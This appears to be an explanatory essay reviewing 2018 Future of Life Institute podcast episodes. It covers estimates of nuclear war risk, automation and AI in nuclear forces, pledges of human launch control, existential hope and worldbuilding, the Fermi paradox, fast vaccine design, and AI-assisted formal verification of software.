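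The first step is an event that could start a crisis over Cuba. Hellman counted three in fifty years: the American missiles in Turkey that preceded the 1962 crisis, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three in fifty years is 0.06 a year. The second step is that the event becomes a crisis, which happened once in three times. The third is that someone in the crisis uses a nuclear weapon, and the fourth is that this grows into full-scale war. History offers no count for the last two, so Hellman gave each a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Multiplying the four steps gives the annual risk:

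- Low estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year
- High estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

If the rate stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be about 2% to 39%. Hellman compared the annual risk with living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year.

Hellman called this range a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war except Cuba. It is a lower bound only if his Cuban figures are not too high, and the third step is largely a matter of judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers hadn't known about the nuclear torpedoes or allowed for the battlefield nuclear weapons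 that Soviet forces had in Cuba. This is a good reason to use a higher figure than Bundy's, but using his 1% would make the low estimate ten times smaller. Baum and colleagues thought Hellman should have given ranges for the first two steps as well, because with slightly different luck he might have counted one event or five.

The method is still useful without reliable numbers, because governments can try to reduce the risk at each step. They can avoid provoking a crisis, settle one before anybody uses a nuclear weapon, or stop after the first use. Baum said that whether the fighting would stop there was one of the biggest uncertainties. Russian military thinking included the idea of using a single nuclear weapon to make an opponent back down, as NATO's had earlier in the Cold War, but he did not know whether the opponent would do so or escalate.

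Hellman's later estimates are more alarming. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it once a year. Taken literally, with one bullet in six chambers, the wartime risk is about 17% a year. At that rate, the world would have a roughly even chance of avoiding nuclear war for four years, so the absence of one since 2022 does little to show whether he was right.

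### Accident or intention

Conn asked whether people should worry more about accidental or intentional nuclear war, and neither guest knew. De Neufville gave frightening examples of both. The Cuban missile crisis showed how two governments that each felt threatened could escalate. But in 1995, during a calm period, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian weather rocket might be the first missile in an attack. Norway had warned Russia about the launch, but nobody had told the operators. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

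Keeping missiles on high alert may help to prevent a deliberate attack, because the enemy knows that they will leave before they can be destroyed. But it also increases the danger of a launch by mistake, because leaders have less time to discover an error. Any choice that lowers one risk could raise the other, so a government needs some idea of their relative size to decide how ready to fire its missiles should be.

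Conn objected that high alert seemed to gain nothing, because submarines and bombers could retaliate even if an enemy destroyed the land-based missiles. Baum said he hadn't studied this closely enough to comment. De Neufville thought a surprise attack to disarm the United States was unlikely, and said he would sleep better with the missiles off high alert. He lived in Hawaii, where a false missile warning had woken him that January, and officials took 38 minutes to text a correction. Conn's objection is strong for a country whose submarines can survive an attack, but weaker for countries without such submarines.

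Tegmark was much surer than either guest. On the podcast's year-end episode, he said nuclear war was far more likely to start by accident than on purpose. When announcing the Petrov award, he wrote that mistakes had nearly unleashed American and Russian weapons "dozens of times". The 60 incidents only partly support him. Twenty-nine involve deliberate escalation, including the one actual nuclear war. Another 23, including the bear incident, are mistakes: 15 false alarms, five cases of unintended escalation and three accidents with weapons. The other eight mostly concern terrorists looking for a bomb or uranium.

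These totals can't settle the question, because the list is incomplete and many of the deliberate cases are weak too. One is a study of nuclear options against Iraq that the US Defense Secretary said he had commissioned out of curiosity. Baum had the impression that leaders gave more serious thought to using nuclear weapons in the 1950s than they did later, which would make accidents a larger share of the remaining risk. But he thought worsening relations had made nuclear war more likely in 2018 than ten years before. Tegmark may well be right about accidents, but the historical record doesn't justify his "by far".

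Conn ended by suggesting that nuclear weapons were the most hopeful of the existential risks, since eliminating the weapons would eliminate the risk. Baum replied that countries would also have to give up the ability to build new ones, or they might race to rebuild in a crisis. In September her other guests said that a few extra weapons matter more as arsenals shrink, so a country that cheats when the total is close to zero could gain a great deal.

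### Automation in nuclear forces

The September guests were Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Conn asked what would happen if militaries added AI to nuclear weapons. Both men began by explaining how much automation nuclear systems already had. Satellites and radars detect possible launches, and computers label them before a person sees anything. Stealth bombers need automation to fly, although people control the release of weapons. The Soviet Union had rockets that could fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles below.

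Both guests worried more about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, than about a government letting a machine decide on its own to start a nuclear war, which neither expected. An officer in Petrov's position with a much better warning system might be less inclined to question it. Scharre thought this danger was easy to miss, because everyone would say humans were still in charge.

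*Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast episode that Horowitz recorded in early 2026, gives a more exact account of automation bias. People show this bias if, for example, they treat an algorithm as right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time. He and Lauren Kahn had found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. This suggests that training can help, but that a short course might do harm. The problem also gets worse as systems improve, because nobody relies on an algorithm that is no more accurate than a coin toss.

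Scharre returned to Petrov in October 2025, in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He argued that nobody could properly train an AI to recognise a surprise nuclear attack, or test it afterwards, because there were no real examples. If it reported a 70% chance of an attack, it might not be able to explain why. He described VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s meant to predict an American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending in reports, so they sent in worthless ones. Scharre recommended checking any warning against a second system with different algorithms and data.

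Horowitz answered in 2026 that human operators have no real examples either and learn from the same simulations. He thought people should ask how good the humans were before judging a machine too unreliable. This is a fair reply about detecting a launch, the case he had in mind, but Petrov's best argument was about American strategy, which he didn't learn from a simulated launch. In 2018 Scharre had said that AI lacked this kind of understanding of context, and that it might be five or fifty years away. Today's language models can easily explain why five missiles would make a poor first strike, but it helps that Petrov's story is so well known, and an unfamiliar false alarm would be a harder test.

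### Perimeter and the weaker nuclear powers

The Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear launch. Scharre cautioned that accounts of it are contested. Soviet leaders could reportedly switch it on during a crisis. If Moscow then stopped communicating for a certain time, the system would pass authority to an officer in a bunker, who could order a retaliatory strike.

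Americans were horrified when they learned about Perimeter after the Cold War, but Scharre thought it had made a lot of sense for the Soviet Union. Such a machine is usually meant to frighten the enemy, as in *Dr. Strangelove*, but the Soviets never told the Americans about Perimeter and built it to take pressure off their own leaders. If a warning was ambiguous, the leaders could wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate even if the warning was real and they were killed. Perimeter may therefore have made a false alarm like Petrov's less dangerous, while increasing the danger that one officer would act on a mistaken belief that Moscow had been destroyed.

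Horowitz generalised from this that a country confident it can retaliate after any attack has little reason to automate, because it has time to think. If a country fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes, it has a reason to automate so that it can respond faster, even when no human is available. He therefore expected weaker nuclear powers to be more tempted by automation than the United States. In 2026 he named North Korea as a worry, but admitted that his argument might apply to almost every nuclear power. Russia and China have long feared an American first strike, so perhaps only the United States feels secure.

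He also thought autocrats had an extra reason to automate, because they don't trust their own people and would like to depend on fewer of them. But he argued that leaders of every kind want the final say in a crisis, and a machine that launches by itself takes that away. He thought the wish for control had so far been stronger.

Scharre and Horowitz disagreed in 2018 about whether to seek an international norm against putting nuclear weapons on drones. Scharre wanted one because a drone on patrol could have an accident with no one aboard. Horowitz agreed that such drones were a bad idea, but doubted that a norm would persuade a country that thought its missile silos were vulnerable. Russia was already working on a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, and by 2026 Horowitz said public sources suggested Russia had at least tested it. He described the idea as leaving the drone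 off the American coast in case Russia ever needed it, which is very close to what Scharre had wanted to prohibit.

### Faster conventional war

Horowitz thought the most dangerous use of AI was outside nuclear forces. If AI makes conventional war faster, a country may fear that it will lose before its leaders can respond. It might then let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Either choice would leave less time for someone like Petrov to doubt the alarm. Scharre agreed that the larger risks lay outside the launch decision, and added that someone could release a fake video of a national leader during a crisis.

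Both guests said that AI might also help by giving leaders better information and more time, and Scharre thought tighter control over their own forces could prevent accidents that an enemy might mistake for deliberate moves. But he worried that countries modernising their arsenals were thinking more about making sure the weapons would work than about preventing their use by mistake.

By 2025 Scharre was warning of "flash wars", in which automated forces escalate faster than people can intervene. He compared them to sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms, except that no one can suspend a war as an exchange suspends trading. He thought fighting at this speed was probably decades away. Horowitz was calmer in 2026, saying that experts often exaggerated the risk of escalation and that the Pentagon was adopting useful AI too slowly. He still considered conventional war at machine speed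 a serious danger for countries unsure of their ability to retaliate.

### Promises of human control

Since 2018, governments have promised to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. The United States did so in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and then in a joint statement with Britain and France. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Horowitz told Texas National Security Review that he thought leaders had good reasons to keep such commitments, but that no one could verify them because no country will let a rival inspect its nuclear software. He called Russia the "wild card" because it seemed sceptical of automated launch but had built Perimeter and Poseidon.

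The promises address the danger that Scharre and Horowitz thought least likely in 2018, a machine deciding by itself to launch. The promises still allow automated warning systems, and Horowitz pointed out that a country could keep human control while planning to launch on warning. Even Perimeter might comply, since it left the final decision to an officer.

Scharre wanted Britain, France and Russia to join the American and Chinese commitment, and he wanted it to define control more clearly, which could deal with some of these gaps. But his proposal would still leave out North Korea, India and Pakistan, although by Horowitz's reasoning countries with smaller and more vulnerable arsenals have the most to gain from automation.

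## Existential hope: what the year-end guests wanted from the future

Conn changed her usual format for the last episode of 2018, released on 21 December. She interviewed six people over a few days, and the Future of Life Institute merged the recordings into one programme, so the guests rarely responded to one another. Tegmark and Aguirre came from FLI. Gaia Dempsey was an entrepreneur whose new company, 7th Future, helped organisations plan for the long term. Allison Duettmann worked at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, and had created the website existentialhope.com. Josh Clark, co-host of the podcast *Stuff You Should Know*, had just released a ten-part series on how humanity might end. Anders Sandberg studied the far future at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

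Tegmark and Aguirre began by looking back on FLI's year. Besides the weapons pledge and the Petrov award, they were pleased with $2 million in grants, funded by Elon Musk, to ten groups working on safe general AI. California's legislature had also endorsed the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of an FLI conference. Aguirre said the legislators had approached FLI.

The rest of the episode was about the future. Conn (2018) wrote in a companion article, *Planning for Existential Hope*, that FLI worked on existential risks because it was confident that humanity could have a wonderful future if it overcame them. Society first had to decide what that future should be, and her guests differed on this.

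### The original definition and the guests' versions

Cotton-Barratt and Ord coined the term "existential hope" in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), while trying to repair the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined it as a risk that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This looks like a catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires.

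Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore used expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, so the regime counts as one from the day it takes power. If people later escape, expected value jumps back up. They called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after J.R.R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and existential hope is the chance of one. They thought the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because it may have made the planet's future much more valuable.

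Duettmann explained this definition on the podcast. But when Conn asked the guests what existential hope meant to them, most described an attitude. Tegmark said it meant envisioning an inspiring future and doing everything possible to bring it about. Duettmann talked about choosing to try without a guarantee of success. Dempsey called it the opposite of nihilism and recommended Viktor Frankl's book about finding meaning in Auschwitz. Sandberg came closest to the original definition when he said the future might be grander than people expect, with chances nobody has noticed yet.

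Existential hope in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense is a chance of something good, so it doesn't depend on anyone's mood. A gloomy engineer may increase it by inventing a cheap source of clean energy. Feeling hopeful affects that chance only if hopeful people do more to improve it, and much of the episode was an argument that they do.

### Hope against fear

Duettmann thought many people find it more motivating to work towards something good than to avoid something bad. Tegmark applied this to humanity as a whole. He said students who come to him for career advice start with what they hope to do, not with the possibility of being murdered or getting cancer, but as a species people frighten themselves with films like *Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. He called a shared positive vision the secret of cooperation. He said Kennedy's vision of going to space led to the investment in science that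 eventually produced Silicon Valley, and that positive visions also unified Germany and Italy and kept the American states from fighting more civil wars.

These examples are weaker than he made them sound. A student can choose a career without anyone else agreeing to it. In the other cases, people had an enemy as well as a positive vision. The United States joined the space race because the Soviet Union was winning it, and Congress passed a large education act in 1958, as a defence measure, before Kennedy took office. Bismarck unified Germany through three wars, and the southern states joined during the last of them, against France. Italian unification also took wars, mainly with Austria, and the American union survived because one side won a civil war.

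Clark's own story also fits the claim poorly. He started his series out of curiosity after reading a paper by Bostrom, and became convinced that the danger was real. He said he came to love people far more because he saw how close they were to catastrophe. More than a year of studying disasters had made him more committed, and he thought the first step was to get more people talking about the risks.

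Another, more basic reply is that people can prevent a catastrophe without agreeing on a goal. Almost any idea of a good life requires somebody to be alive. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted opposite futures but still agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The people who signed FLI's weapons pledge likewise had to agree only on something they would not do.

Tegmark could answer that agreements based on fear are fragile, and the talks in Geneva show how easily governments can block them. But the governments that objected there wanted to keep their military options, and it is hard to see how an inspiring picture of the future would have changed that. Duettmann's point about motivation is more convincing. The work takes years, and she may well be right that few people will do it for a future in which survival is the only success. That is a reason for each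 person to have some hopeful vision, though people's visions can differ.

### One vision or many

Tegmark hoped that AI researchers from China, the United States, Russia and Europe would converge on shared goals that political leaders everywhere could support. He said Americans and Chinese people could both become better off as long as there was peace. In the far future, he wanted life to spread from Earth through a universe that looked mostly dead to him.

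Duettmann thought a single utopia for everyone was hard to find and perhaps impossible. People now reject much of what passed for moral a century ago, and she expected the same to happen to today's values, so she didn't want anyone to lock them in. She considered coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of having a very capable AI pursue what people would want if they were more like the people they wished to be and had longer to think together. She thought this might work for a few basic human values, because humans share an evolutionary history, but that it would not work for artificial minds with different origins. She therefore wanted a "voluntary world", a framework in which humans and other minds pursue their own interests by cooperating freely. Better cybersecurity would protect them from coercion, and contracts enforced by software would let them make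 promises others could trust.

This framework is less neutral than it sounds, since it puts free choice above other values. Duettmann herself warned that advanced technology might let a small group cause a catastrophe, and a voluntary world would need some way to stop that group against its will.

Separately, Aguirre raised the problem of technologies that people choose and later regret, such as addictive drugs, sugary food and certain online platforms. He asked which judgement should count, the one people make when choosing or the one they make looking back. A world built on free choices may therefore not serve people's interests. Dempsey described a partial remedy she called "time bridges", which are commitments that a person makes in advance. One example was Beeminder, which charges users' credit cards when they fall behind on their goals. It keeps the choice voluntary, but it only helps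 people who already know what they will regret.

Aguirre was also impatient with people who call for a conversation without having it. He said that after the news of the first gene-edited babies, everybody announced that society needed to discuss what to allow. He wanted people to describe attractive and plausible futures in detail, argue over them, and then work out which institutions to start building now.

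His own hopes were mainly about culture. Slavery, the subjection of women and mass poverty had once been normal, and he hoped that people in 100 years would find his own time just as backward. He was much less excited about gadgets and a higher GDP. Technology could still make social progress easier, as Conn thought household appliances had done for feminism. Aguirre expected cheap and tasty meat substitutes to do more for animals than moral argument alone. He suggested choosing a social problem first and then looking for an invention that would help.

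FLI held some of the debate he wanted within weeks. At a conference in January 2019, Tegmark chaired a session called "Destination", with panels on the long-term questions that had most divided participants in a survey. According to the Future of Life Institute's *beneficial agi 2019* programme, these included whether to build superintelligence at all, what should happen to humans, and who or what should be in control. The disagreement among invited specialists suggests that a vision shared by the whole planet was a long way off.

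Duettmann's website was better suited to disagreement because it linked to opposing visions and let visitors comment on shared documents. Readers could compare essays on competition driving everyone to the bottom with Robin Hanson's argument that life at the bottom might not be terrible. The project has lasted, and Wikipedia's *Existential hope* describes it as a public initiative of the Foresight Institute that collects resources and scenarios. Duettmann now runs the institute.

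### Dempsey's worldbuilding

Dempsey offered a method for producing the detailed futures that Aguirre wanted. Worldbuilding comes from fiction and games, where writers invent a whole setting, as Tolkien did for *The Lord of the Rings*. In her version a group works through four stages:

1. The group assembles shared knowledge from research and from experts.
2. It predicts how the systems it has studied will develop and affect each other, and imagines their state at a particular date.
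3. It records that world in linked databases and in pictures that make it feel real.
4. It uses the world to try out policies, products or plans.

She illustrated the second stage by supposing that all education took place in one global virtual reality system, though she didn't expect this to happen. The group would ask what else must be true. Somebody has to run enormous server farms, so either the farms do great environmental damage or computing has become far more efficient. Somebody has to decide what children learn, which raises questions of law and power. When Conn wondered what detention would look like, Dempsey replied that a school could hardly keep pupils in if they could log out whenever they liked, so ideas about punishment might also have to change.

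She said several dozen members of a native Alaskan tribe had used the method to build a future world together, and that the project led to a partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that brought a digital fabrication workshop to their community.

With Conn's help, Dempsey was preparing a larger exercise for the Augmented Intelligence Summit in March 2019, where participants explored a fictional world called Earth 2045. The Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019) describes a world in which general AI exists, but people have carefully avoided building individual systems far beyond human intellect, and they control the AI services they use. On the first evening, groups of five to seven invented a character and imagined a day in that person's life, according to the institute's *AIS Program*.

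FLI said that these assumptions were neither predictions nor necessarily goals, but they limited what participants could learn. Earth 2045 assumed that the hardest problem, keeping control of AI, was already solved. An exercise like this can help people work out what they would want from such a world, or which laws it would need, but not whether they could get there. Dempsey acknowledged that the method depends on the quality of its inputs.

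In 2022, FLI opened worldbuilding to the public through a contest, and then interviewed the creators of eight entries for the podcast series *Imagine a World*. In the winning entry, by Mako Yass of Auckland, drones shaped like doves hand out a pill that cures most diseases, and people can upload their minds. In *Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, AI has improved medicine and therapy, but inequality persists and people live in separate media bubbles with irreconcilable views. FLI asked listeners whether they could get excited about a world with those trade-offs. FLI gave prizes to very different futures, which is closer to Duettmann's approach than to Tegmark's.

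### Why an empty sky might be good news

Sandberg began his case for hope with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where all the aliens were. There are so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each should have produced many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Sandberg said he and his colleagues had made this puzzle worse by working out that a civilisation could settle a large part of the universe using roughly one Mercury-sized planet's worth of material in each galaxy. Visitors could therefore have come from other galaxies as well as the Milky Way.

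The economist Robin Hanson had proposed that at least one step between a dead planet and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely unlikely, and he called it the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed it if it is an early step, such as the origin of life, but probably won't pass it if it is a late one, such as surviving advanced technology. Cotton-Barratt and Ord counted passing any such filter as an existential eucatastrophe, so the biggest one may already have happened.

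*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the paradox to a mistake in how people estimate the number of civilisations. Researchers usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

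Suppose, as a simplified example, that the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its full range, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

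The origin of life had by far the widest range in the real equation. Nobody knows how the first living chemistry formed, and small changes in how complex it had to be make enormous differences to how long it would take to form by chance. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a middle value of one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The average estimated number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. When they instead recombined other researchers' published guesses at random, these figures were 30% and 10%.

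Those probabilities don't yet take account of the silence. How much it changes them depends on what people think they would have seen:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
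| Nobody has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The silence means that some factor is probably lower than people thought, and the most uncertain factor can fall the furthest. The median estimate for the fraction of planets with life drops by a factor of between 7 and 10<sup>37</sup>, while the median lifespan of civilisations at most roughly halves. Sandberg concluded that the obstacle was probably early, and that an empty sky is very weak evidence about whether humanity will survive. He added that people might still go extinct through their own stupidity.

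Later evidence casts some doubt on the assumption about life's origin. The last common ancestor of everything alive today may have lived 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. This early start could be a selection effect. If intelligence takes four billion years to evolve and Earth stays habitable for little more than five, intelligent life can evolve only on planets where life began early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, accounted for this and still found odds of about 13 to 1 that life starts quickly on planets like Earth.

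Sandberg and colleagues' starting assumption gives roughly even odds of a quick or slow start to life. Combining it with Kipping's figure would lower the probability of a slow start to about 7%, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%. The timing can't rule out an extremely rare origin, because Kipping's comparison assumes that life did arise here in time. Under that assumption, the expected dates are much the same whether the odds of life arising are one in a million or one in a googol.

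If life starts easily, an early obstacle would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in the evolution of complex cells or intelligence. Sandberg and colleagues gave the step to intelligence a range of only three orders of magnitude, and they accepted that their conclusion could fail if the total uncertainty about past steps was less than seven orders of magnitude. Kipping pointed out that the date of the common ancestor may be wrong, and that Earth-like planets may be rare, which would also be an early obstacle. Researchers still disagree about how much life's early start proves, according to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026).

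Sandberg also wondered what finding life on Mars would mean. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) had shown, under two starting assumptions, that discovering primitive life elsewhere should lower people's estimate of humanity's chances of survival. By the same reasoning, Kipping's result is mildly bad news. This assumes that the steps are independent. If whatever makes life common also helps civilisations last, the discovery could be good news. Sandberg and colleagues tested two ways the steps might be linked and found only a modest effect.

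### Vaccines at home and software with proofs

Sandberg was cautious about forecasting. He said that nobody can predict an idea, because anyone who could would already have it. But he did give a timeframe for one forecast. Within one or two decades, he said, if a dangerous new germ appeared, a small machine in every home could make protection against it by the next morning. He also described a faster way to develop vaccines. Laboratories would sequence the germ in hours, software would pick out promising targets for the immune system, and automated tests would weed out harmful candidates. A vaccine might then be ready in days or weeks.

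Vaccine design became that fast just over a year later. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's design about two days later. Regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time in between, and Sandberg's timetable had largely reduced them to an automated step. The home machine does not exist in 2026, but his forecast does not fall due until between 2028 and 2038. Even if the machine worked perfectly, there would be no time to test its product on people before everyone used it. A device that can print any protein overnight could also print a toxin, so governments might not want one in every home.

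Conn asked Sandberg why programs crash so much more often than aeroplanes, and he said that people mostly won't pay for better software. Mathematicians can prove that a program is correct, but this had been so expensive that hardly anyone did it, except perhaps some military groups. Sandberg thought such proofs were becoming essential because civilisation had come to depend on insecure systems.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed how much easier formal verification had become. They used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build other software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) agrees with Sandberg about the past, when such proofs took experts years and were impractical for most projects.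 Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the new proofs ran to 180 million lines.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 specified ways of running the code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Within those limits the programs will not crash, but they could still give a wrong answer. Sandberg had also wanted assurance that powerful AI systems would have helpful motives and would not misbehave on their owners' orders. A proof that a program won't crash does not provide that assurance, which he thought would take entirely new forms of engineering.
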